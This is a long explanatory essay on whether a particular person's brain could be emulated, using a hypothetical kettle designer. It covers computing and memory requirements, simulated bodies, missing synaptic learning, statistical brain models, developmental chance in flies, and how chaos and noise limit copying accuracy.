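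Researchers could begin to test this in mice. The MICrONS project recorded the activity of nearly 12,000 of the excitatory neurons in its map, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical*. Modellers could learn a rule from some of those neurons and test whether it predicts the activity of the rest. A more relevant test would check whether the rule can predict the differences between two mice that had learned different skills, using only their scans.

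## Running the model: computers, a body and continued learning

Even if modellers found the right value for every parameter in the designer's brain, a computer would still have to update all her neurons and synapses thousands of times for each second of thought. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They based this on two kinds of model neuron. One is a single point, as in the model of fly feeding, and the other has five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels. If human neurons have the same needs, a whole human brain would require:

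- 86 × 10⁹ neurons × 0.3 to 4 million operations = 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second;
- 86 × 10⁹ neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory.

Most of the arithmetic is for synapses. Updating a simple point neuron takes at most about 40 operations per millisecond, or 40,000 a second, which is a small part of the 300,000. Scaling up from the mouse by synapses instead of neurons would give slightly lower totals, because a mouse has about 0.08 per cent as many neurons as a human but, by an estimate Sandberg and Bostrom cite, 0.1 per cent as many synapses.

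Machines of this size already exist. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. One copy of the designer would use 2 to 20 per cent of its arithmetic capacity but 24 to 48 per cent of its memory. Memory would therefore limit El Capitan to two to four copies at once, fewer than the five her employer wants. Supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million.

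### Why the real requirement is probably higher

The estimate leaves out neuromodulators, long-term plasticity and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It counts only the operations in the model's equations, although real programs also spend time waiting for data. It also excludes the work of fitting the model's parameters, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider too variable to estimate. Five compartments per neuron may also be too few, since a highly detailed model could need hundreds.

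Sandberg and Bostrom calculated how the requirements grow as a model of the human brain includes more biology:

| What the model tracks | Memory | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and the changing state of each synapse | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁹ |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10 petabytes | 10²² |
| Concentrations of about 100 small molecules in each part | 1,000 petabytes | 10²⁵ |
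| Concentrations of about 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each part | 10,000 petabytes | 10²⁶ |
| Where the proteins are within each part | 1 million petabytes | 10³⁰ |
| Every molecule separately | 3 × 10¹¹ petabytes | 10⁴³ |

Their table lists 10¹⁸ operations in the first row, but its inputs (10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations each, 1,000 updates a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. The 10¹⁹ figure is still well above the 2025 estimate, partly because 10¹⁵ synapses is at the top of the range neuroscientists give for the human brain.

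Most of the experts polled in 2007 expected the necessary level of detail to fall within the first three rows, where the amount of arithmetic required varies by a factor of a million. The second row assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron, compared with at most five in the 2025 estimate. Running the second-row model would take the processing power of nearly 6,000 El Capitan supercomputers, but the memory of only two. If the designer's skill depends on this much electrical detail, arithmetic will be the main obstacle, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected.

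### Moving data between chips

For simpler models, memory and data transfer are bigger problems than arithmetic speed. A Blackwell Ultra, a graphics processor (GPU) from 2025, does arithmetic fast enough for a model of a whole mouse brain, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has only 288 gigabytes. Just holding the current state of a human brain model would take 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors.

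Once the neurons are spread over thousands of chips, a single spike may have to reach synapses on many of them. The chips can spend more time waiting for one another's spikes than solving the equations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips exchange data has grown by a factor of only 1.4. Memory has lagged too. El Capitan does arithmetic about 42,000 times faster than a leading Japanese supercomputer of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

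Golosio and colleagues concluded that Leonardo Booster, a machine with 3,456 linked computers, could handle about 35 trillion randomly wired connections, according to Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer*. That is about a fifth of the 164 trillion synapses that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the human neocortex. A real brain might be easier to divide among computers than a random network, because many of its connections are local and a program could keep neighbouring neurons on the same chip.

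Programs can also avoid a lot of arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Human cortical neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, but a conventional program updates everything about 10,000 times a second, so most updates are to synapses that have received no new spike. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that skipping those updates would reduce the arithmetic at least a hundredfold.

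Sandberg and Bostrom expected no such gain, because they assumed that conventional programs already left idle synapses alone. In their example, a neuron has 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, so it has 10,000 arrivals to process each second. The conventional program has the same number of time steps, so the two methods take about equally long. The gain thus depends on how much a synapse does between spikes. Either way, the computer has to store all the synapses.

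### Simulations as large as a brain

In 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. According to SciTechDaily, the model had nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It was detailed enough to show electrical signals spreading along the neurons' branches. The researchers based it on the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions, which combine measurements from many mice. They had no synapse map of the whole cortex, so they must have used general rules to decide which cells connect. Their model may behave like mouse cortex in general, but it can't contain anything a particular mouse learned.

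Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* relays a *New Scientist* report about a team led by Markus Diesmann at Germany's Jülich Research Centre. The team has reportedly shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network of 20 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex. Diesmann argues that large networks can do things that small ones can't, which is a good reason to build one even without a scan. But the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny told *New Scientist* that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

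An older simulation illustrates Nowotny's point. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on only 27 processors. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that his program generated each connection when needed instead of storing it, and took 50 days to simulate one second. The network had more neurons than a human brain, but it kept no lasting record of its synapses, so it could not have stored what the designer has learned.

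The Digital Twin Brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, uses more data from real people. It has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Its builders used MRI and other scans to estimate how many neurons each part of the brain contains and how likely one part is to connect to another. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled MRI recordings of people looking at pictures. Across the cortex, the correlation between simulated and real signals was 0.75. The correlation between the model's predictions of people's emotional ratings of the pictures and their actual ratings was 0.655.

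These results are respectable, but each voxel of the scans was three millimetres wide and contained about two million neurons on average. The model's individual connections, both within and between voxels, are guesses. A model can therefore match brain scans fairly well without including the synapses that make a designer's skills different from an accountant's.

The Digital Twin Brain also ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so simulating an eight-hour working day would take 22 to 40 days. A model of the human cerebellum on an earlier Japanese supercomputer ran 578 times slower than real time. A slow copy of the designer could still draw in a simulated studio that ran equally slowly, but it couldn't talk to a client on the phone.

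### What a body supplies

When the designer draws a curve, her brain sends commands to the muscles of her hand. Sensors in her skin, muscles and tendons send back signals about the pressure and position of the pencil, and her eyes send signals about the line. Her nervous system uses these signals to correct the movement before she finishes it. A brain model without a body would receive none of these signals, and its commands would have no effect.

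Sandberg and Bostrom propose adding two programs. One simulates the body, turning the brain's commands into movement and sending back sensations. The other simulates the surroundings, such as the paper and the desk. The model could instead control a robot. They estimate that simulating the body would take about 100 trillion operations a second, and convincing surroundings several hundred trillion. Together, that is only a few per cent of the lowest estimate for the brain.

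Researchers have built much simpler versions for animals, none of which has had to control a hand. In a 2005 model of the worm *C. elegans*, the body is a chain of rigid links, and simulated motor neurons bend the joints. Models of lampreys and stick insects add sensors that measure how far muscles have stretched, so the simulated animal can adjust when water or the ground pushes against it. Newer worm models combine neurons, body mechanics and surroundings, and reproduce some basic behaviours.

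The map of the fly's brain and nerve cord, published in 2026, suggests that this feedback is central to movement. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* estimates how strongly each neuron influences every other. It does this by feeding a steady signal into one neuron and passing it through the network, weighting each connection by its share of the receiving neuron's synapses. It found that the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs are influenced mainly by sensors in the same part of the body. For example, sensors in the fly's throat have the most influence on its throat muscles. Longer connections coordinate these local loops, and brain regions involved in learning and navigation seem to supervise them.

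The scores come only from the wiring and ignore whether a connection excites or inhibits, so researchers still have to test them in living flies. But the scores raise a problem for anyone who copies only a brain. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, described earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. She thinks local loops drive most of a fly's actions, but says it is unclear whether human behaviour works the same way.

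Humans may rely less on such loops outside the brain. A fly's nerve cord contains about an eighth of its central neurons, while the human spinal cord has about one neuron for every 6,000 in the brain. But the human cord also learns, so a scan of the designer's brain alone would miss whatever her cord had learned. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest connecting the copy to a generic spinal cord, but they warn that the copy might need months of rehabilitation, during which its simulated body would be essentially paralysed. Scanning her own cord too would be a sensible precaution, since it weighs only about 2.5 per cent as much as her brain.

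The body also changes the brain's chemistry through hormones, nutrients and dissolved gases. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the human body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds, whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer. Tracking them would take little computing power, but determining how each one affects the many types of neuron in the designer's brain would be harder.

### What the designer's copy would need

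Researchers disagree about how closely a simulated body must match the original. Practised movements are tuned to the length and weight of a person's limbs, which favours a close match. But people can lose a limb or have an organ replaced without losing their memories. The designer could still reject a bad handle if her arm were in plaster, so her judgement probably needs a less faithful body than her drawing does.

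At a minimum, the copy would need good vision. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a photorealistic scene would take 500 to 1,000 trillion operations a second, and perhaps fewer if the program rendered fine detail only where the eyes were looking. They also point out that people can miss inaccuracies in simulated surroundings. People may overlook a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and a 3 per cent change when they are. Such errors are acceptable for most purposes, but they might matter for a designer whose job is to judge proportions. If the display stretched every kettle by 3 per cent, her copy could make decisions that suited the displayed shape but not the real one.

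The copy would also need language to understand a brief and explain its choices. Text on a simulated screen would be enough at first, although the copy would still have to move its eyes to read and its fingers to reply. Simulated hearing and speech would make meetings easier.

To draw, the copy could use a simulated arm and tablet, or engineers could read its intended movements directly from its motor cortex, as brain implants do for paralysed people. Users of Neuralink's implant, which has 1,024 electrodes, have controlled a cursor at up to 8 bits per second. Engineers could read every neuron in the copy's motor cortex, so they should be able to achieve a much higher rate, but the copy would probably need practice to draw well this way.

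The copy would also need some bodily signals, including balance, the position of its limbs, and a daily cycle of alertness and sleep. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. An employer who gave the copy only a screen and a text box might mistake the effects of this deprivation for a failed scan.

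Touch is the hardest sense to leave out or imitate. The designer's judgment of which handles will trouble weak wrists probably depends on how a foam model's weight pulls on her own wrists. Realistic simulated touch may need thousands of updates a second and a good model of how skin and materials deform. Without realistic touch, the copy could still judge how a handle looks and perhaps remember how similar ones felt, but someone else would have to test the foam model.

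### A working day with frozen synapses

Neither of the model types behind the 2025 computing estimate includes long-term plasticity, so Zanichelli and colleagues say that such emulations could not form new memories. The more complex type lets synapses strengthen or weaken after repeated use, but those changes fade within seconds, so the emulation could not use them to retain what it learned during a design project that takes months.

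Suppose the copy starts work at nine o'clock, when a hotel chain asks for a kettle that guests can lift safely with wet hands. The copy understands the request from knowledge the designer already had. While it pays attention, it can hold the request in mind through continuing brain activity. By half past nine it has sketched eight handles, which it can compare because they are all on the page.

At ten, an engineer calls to say that the factory can't mould a grip with such a tight curve. This is the first time the copy needs a lasting new memory. It understands the problem and discusses it sensibly, but then it returns to the sketches and its attention moves on. Its synapses haven't changed to record the limit, so it may draw the same curve again at eleven.

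In the afternoon the copy tries a foam model and finds that the handle twists in a wet hand. The designer would remember that feeling and allow for it in her next sketch, but the copy forgets it as soon as it thinks about something else. At four, the client asks why the latest version repeats an idea they rejected at lunch, and by the next morning the copy doesn't know the project exists.

People with severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain have a similar difficulty with new facts and events, but they can still learn some new movements through practice. A frozen copy couldn't do even that, so it would never get used to its simulated arm.

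The employer could help by giving the copy a written summary every few minutes, including the factory's limit and the client's objections. This might be enough for a simple project, but the copy would have to keep rereading a growing file, and some of what the designer learns from handling a model is hard to write down. Notes also couldn't make the copy better at judging a new type of product.

A frozen copy could still be useful for short tasks. The employer could show it twelve sketches, ask which two to develop, and restart it from the same saved state for the next question. The copy would keep some of the designer's judgement but couldn't carry out a project.

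### Adding learning to the model

Modellers already have rules for lasting changes in synapses. In a common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse becomes stronger if the sending neuron fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weaker if the receiving neuron fires first.

Simple versions of this rule miss the effects of firing rate and of rapid bursts of spikes. More elaborate versions follow several spikes at a time or track the calcium that enters the receiving neuron. Modellers also need a way to limit how much synapses strengthen. If joint activity always strengthens a synapse, and a stronger synapse produces more joint activity, its strength can keep increasing unchecked.

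Computing power isn't the main reason so few brain models learn. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a 2007 simulation of 8 million simple neurons, each with 6,300 synapses, that included a learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity and ran at a tenth of real speed on 4,096 processors. In a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, storing one extra four-byte number for each synapse would take 400 terabytes, adding 15 to 30 per cent to the memory estimate.

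Finding out which rules the designer's synapses follow is harder. Lasting changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions, which are difficult to follow in living tissue. A complete model would also have to grow new synapses and remove old ones, as brains do when they learn. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers still mostly cannot track such changes reliably. This problem doesn't arise in the fly models of feeding and motion vision because their connections stay fixed while they run.

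Learning could also damage the copy. New experience would alter some of the same synapses that store the designer's existing skill. If the simulation's learning rule changed their strength slightly too easily, it could gradually overwrite what she knew. The copy might do well in its first week but be noticeably worse at designing kettles a year later.

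## Why a brain built to the same plan would lack the person's skill

Instead of scanning the designer, modellers could build a typical human brain from data on many people. It might have the right regions and kinds of neuron, and realistic activity, and people would reasonably call it similar to her brain. Whether it could do her job depends on which features the two brains share.

A simulation might share only a general design with the person's brain, with a cortex, a hippocampus and a striatum connected in the usual way and following the usual rules of learning. Her accountant's brain has that design too. A closer model would also match the statistics of her wiring, such as how many neurons of each type lie in each layer of the cortex and how often one type connects to another. The accountant's brain would probably come close to matching those statistics as well. Her brain and the accountant's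 differ most in their learned content, meaning the particular arrangement of strong and weak synapses formed over each person's life.

We can learn very little about that arrangement from statistics. In Hoshiba and colleagues' example of two groups of neurons, A and B, swapping the sizes of their spines would leave the average size unchanged but make the other group fire. Five strong and five weak synapses can be arranged in 10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252 ways, all with the same average strength. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, half of them strong, the number of arrangements has more than 3,000 digits.

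Her genes could not specify the arrangement either. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, so it holds less than 0.8 gigabytes. The lowest estimate of what a brain's synapses could store is 24 terabytes, about 30,000 times as much. A short set of instructions can generate a large regular structure, but irregular details have to come from experience or chance.

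Most of the designer's skill must be learned content. When she was five, her brain already had its general design, but she knew nothing about moulding costs. The rotarod experiment also supports this, because shrinking only the mice's recently enlarged spines was enough to remove their skill. The designer's genes may have made her quick to learn, but a baby with the same genes would still have to learn about kettles.

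### Blue Brain: rat cortex built from statistics

The Blue Brain Project in Lausanne is the best-known attempt to build a model of brain tissue from statistics. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, claimed in 2009 that he would build a digital human brain within ten years. The model the project published in January 2026 covers only part of a rat's brain. It has 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses in a region of cortex that handles touch (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)*).

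The researchers had no synapse map of this region. They filled the region with copies and statistical variants of 1,017 neurons that had been traced in detail, following estimates of how densely each type occurs in each layer. They then inferred 9.1 billion local synapses from where the neurons' output fibres overlapped with their neighbours' dendrites. They added another 4.1 billion between more distant parts of the region, using data on which parts connect and in which layers the fibres end. The model represents a 14-day-old rat, but some measurements came from mice, adult rats or neighbouring areas. It therefore doesn't reproduce the wiring of any individual rat.

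At first the model produced no activity, because it lacked the input that real cortex receives from the rest of the brain. The researchers added a noisy background signal and adjusted ten numbers that control it. At suitable settings, the neurons in each layer fired slightly less than once a second on average, which fits the best estimates for living animals. They also gave the model signals recorded in the thalamus when an animal's whisker moved. Of the 72 settings they tried, 21 produced responses whose timing passed a first comparison with real cortex, and many of those matched to within milliseconds.

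Isbister and colleagues then recreated five laboratory experiments, two of which they had used for calibration. In one of the others, silencing excitatory neurons in layer 4 of the cortex weakened the response in the layers above, as it does in living animals. Another recreated a study of vision in mice. The model reproduced several of its results, but one class of inhibitory neuron did not show the sensitivity to contrast seen in the mice.

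The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticises this approach in *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021). He says Markram hoped to generate many possible connectomes until he arrived at a plausible full brain, "realistically connected in the statistical sense". Frégnac argues that lifelike activity does not show that such a model works as a brain does. Sparse firing and travelling waves also appear in much simpler models, so finding them in a detailed one is weak evidence that the details are right. In *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* (2021), Marder complains that Markram began with deep respect for the richness of biology, but that his method then averaged it away.

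One of the project's own experiments supports Frégnac's point. Isbister and colleagues rewired the model so that the targets of its inhibitory neurons more closely matched those in the electron microscope map of mouse cortex. After the researchers readjusted the background signal, the rewired model reached the same target firing rates as the original. Its responses to a whisker movement became stronger in the upper layers and slightly weaker in the deepest ones. So two different wiring diagrams could produce realistic resting activity, and neither came from a particular animal.

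The project defends the model as a research instrument. Frégnac quotes Markram telling *Science* in 2011 that his team was building "a facility to build brain models". Isbister and colleagues add that they used measured values where they could. They set the strength of synapses from single-cell data and did not change it afterwards to improve the network's activity, so they had only those ten numbers to adjust. They can also do experiments that are impossible in an animal. For example, they cut only the connections from layer 4 to the layers above, without silencing any cells. The response weakened almost as much as when the cells were silenced, which suggests that layer 4 acts on those layers directly.

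This is a good reason to use the model to study rat cortex. But predicting what rats have in common gives the designer's employer no reason to expect that a human version would contain her judgement. *Flagship Afterthoughts* (Frégnac, 2023) makes a related criticism of the coarser models later favoured by the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that Markram helped to found. These models treat differences between cells as random variation around an average, but Frégnac argues that the differences carry information.

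### Flies with the same genes and different habits

Even if modellers could grow a brain in a computer from the designer's genes instead of using averages, experiments on flies suggest that it would differ from hers before any training began, because chance affects how a brain develops. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, traced a habit of individual fruit flies to such differences.

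Researchers put one fly at a time on a platform surrounded by water, between two black stripes that it could see but not reach. Flies walk back and forth between the stripes. Some keep to a narrow path and others wander widely, and each fly keeps its habit. The correlation between the same flies' scores on different days was 0.74 to 0.77.

Genes did not explain the habit. Flies from strains inbred for 20 generations varied as much as ordinary flies, and the offspring of the narrowest walkers behaved like the offspring of the widest.

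The explanation lay in a group of visual neurons whose fibres cross from one side of the brain to the other. As the brain develops, interactions between neighbouring cells determine which of two visual areas each fibre reaches. The outcome is partly random, so the left and right sides often end up wired differently. Among 103 flies, those with more asymmetric wiring tended to have narrower paths. The correlation was −0.67, so asymmetry accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in path width (0.67² ≈ 0.45).

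Luck is very unlikely to produce a correlation this strong in 103 animals, even though the researchers compared 36 measures of behaviour with 37 measures of anatomy, and some of those 1,332 pairs would correlate by chance. The correlation also vanished when they silenced the neurons. In another test, they picked 20 flies that walked a wide path and deprived them of sight in one eye, which made the visual input asymmetric, and the flies walked a narrower path. The whole group of 79 flies improved too, so the result doesn't rest only on the 20 wide walkers, which would tend to score less extremely the next time anyway because they were picked for extreme scores.

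Larger wiring accidents also occur. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes occasional oddities among more than 6,000 fly brains. In one brain, a neuron's fibre had crossed to the opposite side. Another had two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once on each side.

Walking towards a stripe is an innate behaviour rather than a learned skill, and the experiment concerned a single circuit, so the 45 per cent does not measure how much chance contributes to a person's ability to design. TheScienceBreaker's *What makes us different* calls it only plausible that chance in brain development explains some human individuality. It suggests differences between identical twins raised together as a possible example, though such twins also have different experiences. At a minimum, the fly results mean that the designer's genes would not be enough to rebuild the brain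 she started with.

### The same lessons with a different start

Different starting points can matter even when two learners study the same examples. This is clear in artificial neural networks, because engineers usually start training them with random connection strengths.

Take a very small network that scores handles by their thickness, x₁, and softness, x₂:

score = a·x₁ + b·x₂

Suppose that in each kettle the network is trained on, thickness and softness are equal, and the correct score is that same number. Any weights a and b that add up to 1 then fit every example. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to its input. Since the two inputs are always equal, a and b change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays what it was at the start.

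| | Starting weights (a, b) | Weights after training | Score for a thick, soft handle (1, 1) | Score for a thick, hard handle (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Network 2 | 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The two networks had the same design and the same training, and both score perfectly on the kettles they were trained on. But when given a new kettle with a thick, hard handle, one rates it as good and the other doesn't.

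The fifty fly-vision models of Lappalainen and colleagues differed similarly on upward and downward motion. Better examples can reduce such differences. One example of a thick, hard handle with the correct score would have made both small networks give the same answer. But a designer's career leaves many more possibilities open, because materials, prices and fashions change together and nobody can try every combination.

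### Understand the brain first, or copy it first?

Direct copying avoids this problem because it reproduces the designer's finished connections instead of training new ones. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes doubts that direct copying can work. He thinks researchers should first discover how the brain's learning algorithms work, and then load them with what one person has learned.

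He says a direct copy would be a program like an enormous parts list, recording that neuron 782,384,364 has certain properties and connects to certain other neurons through certain types of synapse. His alternative would look more like the code of a complicated machine-learning system, with procedures that people can read and quantities with names such as "prediction error vector". A scan would supply the person's experience, beliefs and desires as huge tables of numbers that nobody could read.

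| | Direct copying | Algorithms first |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers must know | How every type of neuron and synapse responds to its inputs | What each circuit computes and how it learns |
| What they take from the designer's scan | Her wiring and the properties of its parts | Her learned content, converted into the numbers the algorithms use |
| How it could fail | An unknown mechanism changes the behaviour, and nobody can tell which one | Researchers misunderstand an algorithm, or discard as noise something her skill needs |

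One of his examples is the release of oxytocin during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus fires in a synchronised burst, releasing a pulse of the hormone that makes milk flow. Neither synapses nor electrical junctions link these neurons, and researchers took about twenty years to explain how they synchronise. A 2008 model reproduced the bursts only by including chemicals released from the dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Someone who knew the circuit's purpose could simply have programmed a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

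Some neurons also depend on input from hours earlier. An animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting a new food learns to avoid it. The taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Researchers who assumed that those neurons depend only on the last few seconds of input would not be able to make sense of their data. A copy of the designer could do without this reflex, but Byrnes suspects that something similar makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago. The designer would need that whenever she came back to a sketch after lunch.

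He also argues that direct copying may not mean studying fewer things. The brain has many strange components, such as a junction in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two, so there may be as many types of component as types of circuit. He puts the number of circuit types at a few thousand at most, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify everything in the brain and body. But those genes also have to specify the components, so the same limit reduces the amount to study in both approaches.

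His better argument is that modellers need to know what a circuit is for to see when their version fails and to judge whether a missing chemical matters. Otherwise they have a model that behaves wrongly and cannot tell which of thousands of omissions is to blame.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, Hanson defends direct copying. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the rest of its chemistry, most of which modellers could ignore. He adds that artificial ears already let deaf people hear. This is encouraging, but engineers who build an artificial ear know what it is supposed to do, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the circuits a person uses to judge a kettle.

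Byrnes rejects direct copying only because he doesn't believe it is feasible. He would prefer it to work because he is concerned with the safety of advanced AI. He thinks a copy of a kind, clever person would be hard to misuse if nobody understood how it worked, since random changes would mostly break it. If researchers understood the brain's algorithms, however, somebody could train a new mind with ten times as many neurons in its cortex and a single drive, such as raising a share price.

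Once researchers understand the algorithms, they may find that their scan lacked essential data. Byrnes proposes that they go back and measure it, but imaging may already have destroyed the designer's brain. They would do better to learn the algorithms from other brains while hers stays in storage, and to scan hers last. Both approaches start with a human connectome, which Byrnes expects to be the slow and expensive part, so nobody has to choose between them yet.

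### Training a newcomer instead

A generic emulation, level 4 on the 2008 ladder, could still train as a designer, as people with ordinary brains do. If it ran faster than a human brain, it could study faster, but it would have to wait as long as anyone else for factories and clients.

A brain built to the same plan would not be a copy of this designer, because it would start with different wiring and nobody could give it all the conversations, failed prototypes and chance observations that shaped her. Even if it studied every kettle she ever drew, it might learn different rules from them, as the two small networks did.

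A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests trying to match behaviour directly. He would start by recording a mouse with cameras and sensors in a laboratory, then train an artificial network until a digital mouse behaved like the real one. For the designer, the training data would be her recorded work. That would be too little because, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, so many different brains could have produced the same diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, a model trained on the diary would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

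A portfolio has the same weakness. If the designer made eight recorded yes-or-no decisions a day, 250 days a year for 25 years, the record of those decisions would contain at most 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes. Her sketches and notes would add much more, but they would rarely record why she rejected a handle. The commenter would eventually train a second network to predict the first one's numbers from a brain scan. If she were scanned, this could supply some of what her behaviour leaves out.

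The employer could train a hundred newcomers and keep the one that agreed most often with the person about past kettles. If a client then asked why she gave up on a certain hinge years ago, that newcomer could offer a plausible reason but would not remember her actual reason.

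## How small errors in a copy can change what it does

A direct copy would start from the designer's finished connections, which no newcomer has, but every scan and every model will get some details wrong. Some systems magnify small errors and others remove them. Two simple rules for turning one number into the next show the difference:

x → 4x(1 − x)

x → x/2 + 1

Suppose we run the top rule from 0.3 and then again from 0.300001. The gap between the two runs shrinks at some steps, but on average it doubles. Twenty doublings multiply a number by about a million, so a gap of one millionth should be large after about 20 steps:

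| Step | Run from 0.3 | Run from 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The rule is chaotic even though it contains no randomness. Measuring the starting point more accurately helps little. If the initial gap were a thousand times smaller, the runs would stay together for only about ten more steps.

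Under the other rule, x → x/2 + 1, the gap halves at every step. After 20 steps, a gap of one millionth has shrunk to about a millionth of a millionth, and all runs approach 2 wherever they start. If the designer's brain worked like this, a copy that started in a slightly wrong state would soon closely match it.

### Does the cortex magnify small disturbances?

In a dish, a cortical neuron that receives the same direct stimulation several times can fire nearly the same spikes each time. Cortical neurons' responses vary more in a living brain, and *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* attributes most of that variation to the surrounding network.

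London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, concluded that the living cortex amplifies small disturbances and is therefore noisy. The events that precise spike timing would require were very rare in their recordings, so they think the cortex mainly uses a rate code, in which the information lies in how often neurons fire rather than exactly when. If they are right, a copy could fire many of its spikes at slightly wrong times without losing much.

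The effect of a disturbance also depends on its size. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) describes simulated cortical networks in which very small disturbances die out. But if one neuron skips a single spike, the network's activity diverges exponentially from the course it would have taken. Total activity hardly changes, because the network almost immediately fires an extra spike that compensates for the missing one.

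Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, found that the type of chaos depends on how steeply a neuron's voltage rises as a spike begins, a detail that simple neuron models leave out. A neuron is most sensitive during this rise. If the rise is slow, many incoming spikes arrive during it, and disturbances keep growing throughout the network. If it is fast, few spikes arrive during it, so the network stays nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos that involve only a few neurons. Engelken and colleagues think real cortical circuits have fast rises and this sparse kind of chaos.

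Changing the steepness barely affected how often or how irregularly the simulated neurons fired. A copy could therefore match the designer's firing rates and still be much more or much less sensitive to disturbances than her brain.

Small disturbances can also affect behaviour. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that mice can detect the activation of just 14 or so cortical neurons, firing about 140 spikes in total. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites experiments in which rodents detected the stimulation of a single cell. These results make it unsafe to assume that errors in a few neurons are always averaged out by the rest. They don't show that errors in 14 neurons would make the designer choose a different handle, because noticing a stimulus is a much simpler task.

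### Is it enough to stay within the brain's own noise?

Sandberg and Bostrom respond to the problem of chaos by arguing that a copy's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The designer herself wouldn't do exactly the same things if she could live the same day twice.

Some errors easily meet this standard. Computers round the voltages they store, but dividing a neuron's range of about 120 millivolts into 2¹⁶ levels gives steps of only about 2 microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in electrical recordings of brain tissue at tens of microvolts. They also think a random number generator could adequately replace the brain's own randomness.

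The chaotic rule above supports their reply up to a point. Its two runs soon give different numbers at every step, but over a long time each spends about a fifth of its steps above 0.9. An error in the starting number therefore changes the order of events but not the long-run pattern. An error in the rule can change the pattern too. If we replace the 4 with 3.83, about 4 per cent lower, the sequence settles into a repeating cycle of roughly 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. Not every change of this size has such a large effect, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones will.

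Wrong thresholds or synapse strengths threaten the designer's skill more than losing the activity in her brain at the moment of death. The lost activity changes the state the copy starts from, but wrong thresholds or synapse strengths change how its neurons respond to input for as long as it runs.

Some evidence suggests that a network can tolerate noise. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a simulated network that works out which causes best explain its inputs. Adding a little noise noticeably shifted the spikes but made virtually no difference to the network's accuracy. With 30 times as much noise, the pattern of activity looked completely different, but the errors in the answer grew only modestly.

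A copy that meets the noise standard can still lack the designer's skill. Suppose she picks the better of two handles 90 per cent of the time and her copy does so 60 per cent of the time. She might have made any of the copy's choices, including the bad ones, but the copy is a worse designer. To keep her skill, it has to make good choices as often as she does.

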